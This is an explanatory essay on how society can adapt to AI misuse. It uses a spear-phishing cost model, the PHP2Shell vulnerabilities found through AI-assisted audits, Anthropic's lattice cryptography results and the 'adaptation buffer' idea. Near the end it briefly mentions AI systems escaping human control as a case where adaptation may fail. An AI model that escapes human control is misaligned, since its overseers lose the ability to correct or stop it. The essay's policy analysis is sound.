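Harm from AI follows a chain of events. Somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, the use succeeds, and this leads to wider damage. Adaptation can interrupt the chain at any of the last three steps. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. The criminal wants to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets and sell them to a foreign government. We can estimate the yearly loss as:

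expected damage = attempts × chance of success × average damage per success

Suppose the manufacturer receives 1,000 such emails a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The measures below come from Bernardi and colleagues, but the numbers are invented:

| Measure added | What changes | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $10 million |
| Avoid: hide staff names and contact details | Attempts fall to 700 | $7 million |
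| Defend: let few staff open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval | Success falls to 0.5% | $1.75 million |
| Remedy: store false documents among the real ones | Damage per success falls to $300,000 | $1.05 million |

No single measure removes even 80% of the damage, but together they remove almost 90% because their effects multiply.

Now suppose criminals discover that a model can imitate a manager's voice on the telephone, which triples their success rate. The unprepared company's expected loss rises to $30 million and the prepared company's to $3.15 million, although neither foresaw it. These figures assume that the defences still work, which is most likely if they don't depend on the method of attack. The approval rule would still help unless the criminal could fool the colleague too, but training staff to notice clumsy wording would be useless against a model that writes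 perfectly.

Planners can start from the harm instead of the ability. For example, they can list the ways a city might lose its water supply and ask how the city would cope with each. An undiscovered ability would still have to act through familiar things such as computers, money, laboratory materials or people's trust. Goemans and colleagues point to the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening can stop a dangerous order whichever model helped design it, though a model that was good at disguising DNA sequences might weaken this protection.

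### The time available to prepare

Some preparations are worth making only once people know what the danger is. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), describes an "adaptation buffer", the period when a frontier model has shown what criminals will soon be able to do but most of them cannot do it yet:

adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when people can clearly see the ability coming

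Toner argues that governments should use the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare for it, instead of trying to contain it forever. The best models cost more and more to build, but any given level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep the ability from spreading, a government would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anybody with enough soil came under suspicion.

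Even ordinary nuclear controls have taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

During the buffer, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, encourage companies to build the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological threats by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and funding antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field.

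Governments can give defenders more time to prepare by forecasting abilities earlier or by temporarily delaying their spread. Project Glasswing was an attempt at such a delay. The time available needs to be long enough for defenders to finish their work. A year is little use to a water company that needs 18 months to replace its control software.

Society may have no time to prepare before an unanticipated ability becomes widely available. If users discover a dangerous skill in a model that millions already have, that skill is already widespread when people learn about it. Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. General protections therefore have to be in place beforehand.

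Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to adapt by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. Two events in the autumn of 2026 tested parts of this process.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a website's server.

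The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024. A developer fixing a problem found in an outside audit noticed the first signs of it, but nobody found a working attack. The security team considered several repairs, each with drawbacks, and could not agree on one. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

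The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026, through an OpenAI programme for open-source software, and demonstrated a working attack within two weeks. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and fixing it then became the Foundation's top priority.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the danger |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
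| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixes, a day early |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws |

The maintainers kept the flaws secret for ten weeks to prepare. They publish only PHP's source code, and most users get it from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which needed the fix in advance. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the team also helped repair old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted large hosting companies. Firewall providers such as Cloudflare worked on rules to block attacks on sites that were slow to install the fix.

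News of the PHP flaws leaked two days before the planned announcement. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on the forum Hacker News that gave the flaws' severity and the announcement date. The poster did not know about the secrecy agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP brought the release forward to 21 October. Dusch, who worked on the response, told Barnes that the software supplier Chainguard had also published repaired versions more than six hours early. Attackers can find the flaws by comparing repaired software with the old version, and Dusch says they can now do this much faster.

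*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An up-to-date list of the software they run would have saved them that time, and would help with any other flaw.

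### How far the attacks went

The first known attempted attack came 67 days after Calif's report and four days before the fixes were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported "mass activity" soon after the release. In the second week, however, the security specialist Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract hackers, and of no breach at a real organisation. On 30 October, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) also reported that the expected wave of hacks had not come, though millions of sites and servers had still not been fixed.

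Whittaker gives the coordinated preparation much of the credit. It probably protected many sites, since the largest hosting companies could install the fix early. But it cannot explain why sites without the fix also seem to have escaped. The flaws were hard to exploit, and Sanabria found that none of the publicly available attack programs appeared to work. Both writers think defenders were lucky. Some victims may also have missed a break-in or kept quiet about it.

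OpenAI says that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon's record does not contradict this, because it dates from two months after the August reports. But a human developer had suspected one of the flaws in 2024, and the AI-assisted audits ended two years of indecision by showing how dangerous it was. The attackers behind the October attempt may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves, and nobody has publicly established which.

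By December people were asking whether the response had been an overreaction, a question Irei (2026) takes up in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. A successful defence is hard to tell apart from a false alarm, so it is fairer to judge the response by what people knew on 21 October. By then researchers had shown that the attack worked against PHP's default settings, and somebody had already tried to use it. That justified urgent repairs. Whether it justified taking a site offline depended on what the site held and how soon its owner could install the fix.

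### The lattice cryptography results

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The papers present results that an unreleased Claude model found. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the other describes a new attack. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) adds that the proofs were checked by computer in the language Lean.

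The attack would need a quantum computer. It solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. A typical formula is n^(log n), where n is the size of the problem. If n is 1,024, this gives 2^100 steps with base-2 logarithms, while an exponential method taking 2^n steps would need 2^1,024. Even 2^100 steps is far more than any computer could carry out. These figures only illustrate the rates of growth, and the computing resources the attack would actually need depend on its details.

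In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. To prepare for this, the US standards agency, NIST, opened a public competition for replacement encryption methods in 2016, and researchers around the world tried to break the entries. In 2022 two researchers broke a leading candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

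NIST published its first post-quantum cryptography standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, while a third uses different mathematics. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM that does not use lattices, in case someone finds a weakness in lattice-based methods. The US government had already set 2035 as its target for completing most of the move to post-quantum cryptography.

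This work made the November results much easier to handle because cryptographers could check the attack against published standards they had studied for years. By the end of the day the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

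The competition and the backup were useful because they allowed for a mathematical surprise from any source, even though nobody had designed them with AI mathematicians in mind. However, the episode was only a mild test, since the attack did not break the standards. If it had broken ML-KEM, the backup would have saved years of searching for a replacement, but companies would still have had to install it in a vast number of products.

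That same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to the new standards faster because of other, unpublished discoveries. These concern cryptography now in use, and Britain's cybersecurity agency says they are separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are. Someone who confused these discoveries with Anthropic's work and wrongly concluded that AI had broken the new standards might delay the switch and keep using the older systems that worried the officials.

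Switching to new encryption also does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. A spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once someone finds a way to break the old encryption, so every year of delay exposes more messages.

### Who pays for preparation

Preparation is often underfunded. The 2024 audit of PHP examined only the most critical parts of the code because its budget was limited, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the emergency release, described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. AI has added to their work. Between July and October, the team published 15 flaws and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

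Shared software is hard to fund because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Suppose $10 million of security work would prevent $100 million in losses, spread evenly over a million businesses. Each business would save $100, so none would pay for the work alone, although all would be better off if each paid $10. Governments and foundations can provide some of the money. A German public agency paid for the 2024 audit, and a grant paid for a new PHP security team in May 2026. The developers who repaired the flaws could set aside their other work because the Foundation employed them full time.

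The early repair also stalled because the team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, problems that more money would not have solved. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions. Bernardi and colleagues cite smoking as a warning from public health, since action against it came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

### When the attacker keeps the advantage

In some fields attackers may stay ahead however much defenders prepare. An attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to repair them all. If a program has 100 flaws and the maintainers have a 99% chance of properly repairing each, there is still a 63% chance that at least one remains. One of the seven problems PHP fixed in November was an incomplete repair from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). PHP also runs inside old routers and storage devices, many of which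 will probably never receive a fix. In biology, a new virus could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine.

Defenders can limit harm without closing every gap. An attacker who exploits one flaw may still need many more steps to do serious damage, and backups or spare equipment limit the loss even if every step succeeds. Protective masks work against many airborne viruses, including ones nobody has seen. But these measures are not enough where one success could kill very large numbers of people and no remedy exists, and the case for restricting the ability itself is then much stronger. Toner also supports limited restrictions to gain time, and does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control.

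### Resilience as an excuse

A company might release a dangerous model, say that society will adapt, and keep the income while hospitals, schools and volunteers pay for the protection. Resilience could even increase the total harm. If better defences halve the damage from each risky release but companies respond by making three times as many risky releases, total damage rises by half.

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, and recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society time to prepare. They define adaptation only as reducing harm, taking the spread of an ability as given, so their definition does not support careless release.

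Regulators could guard against the excuse by counting only protections that already work. For example, a developer could point to DNA screening that suppliers carry out today, but not to screening that a government hopes to introduce in three years. Developers could also pay part of the cost, as OpenAI did when it supported the audit of PHP. A regular duty to provide such support would be better, because a company can stop a voluntary programme at any time.
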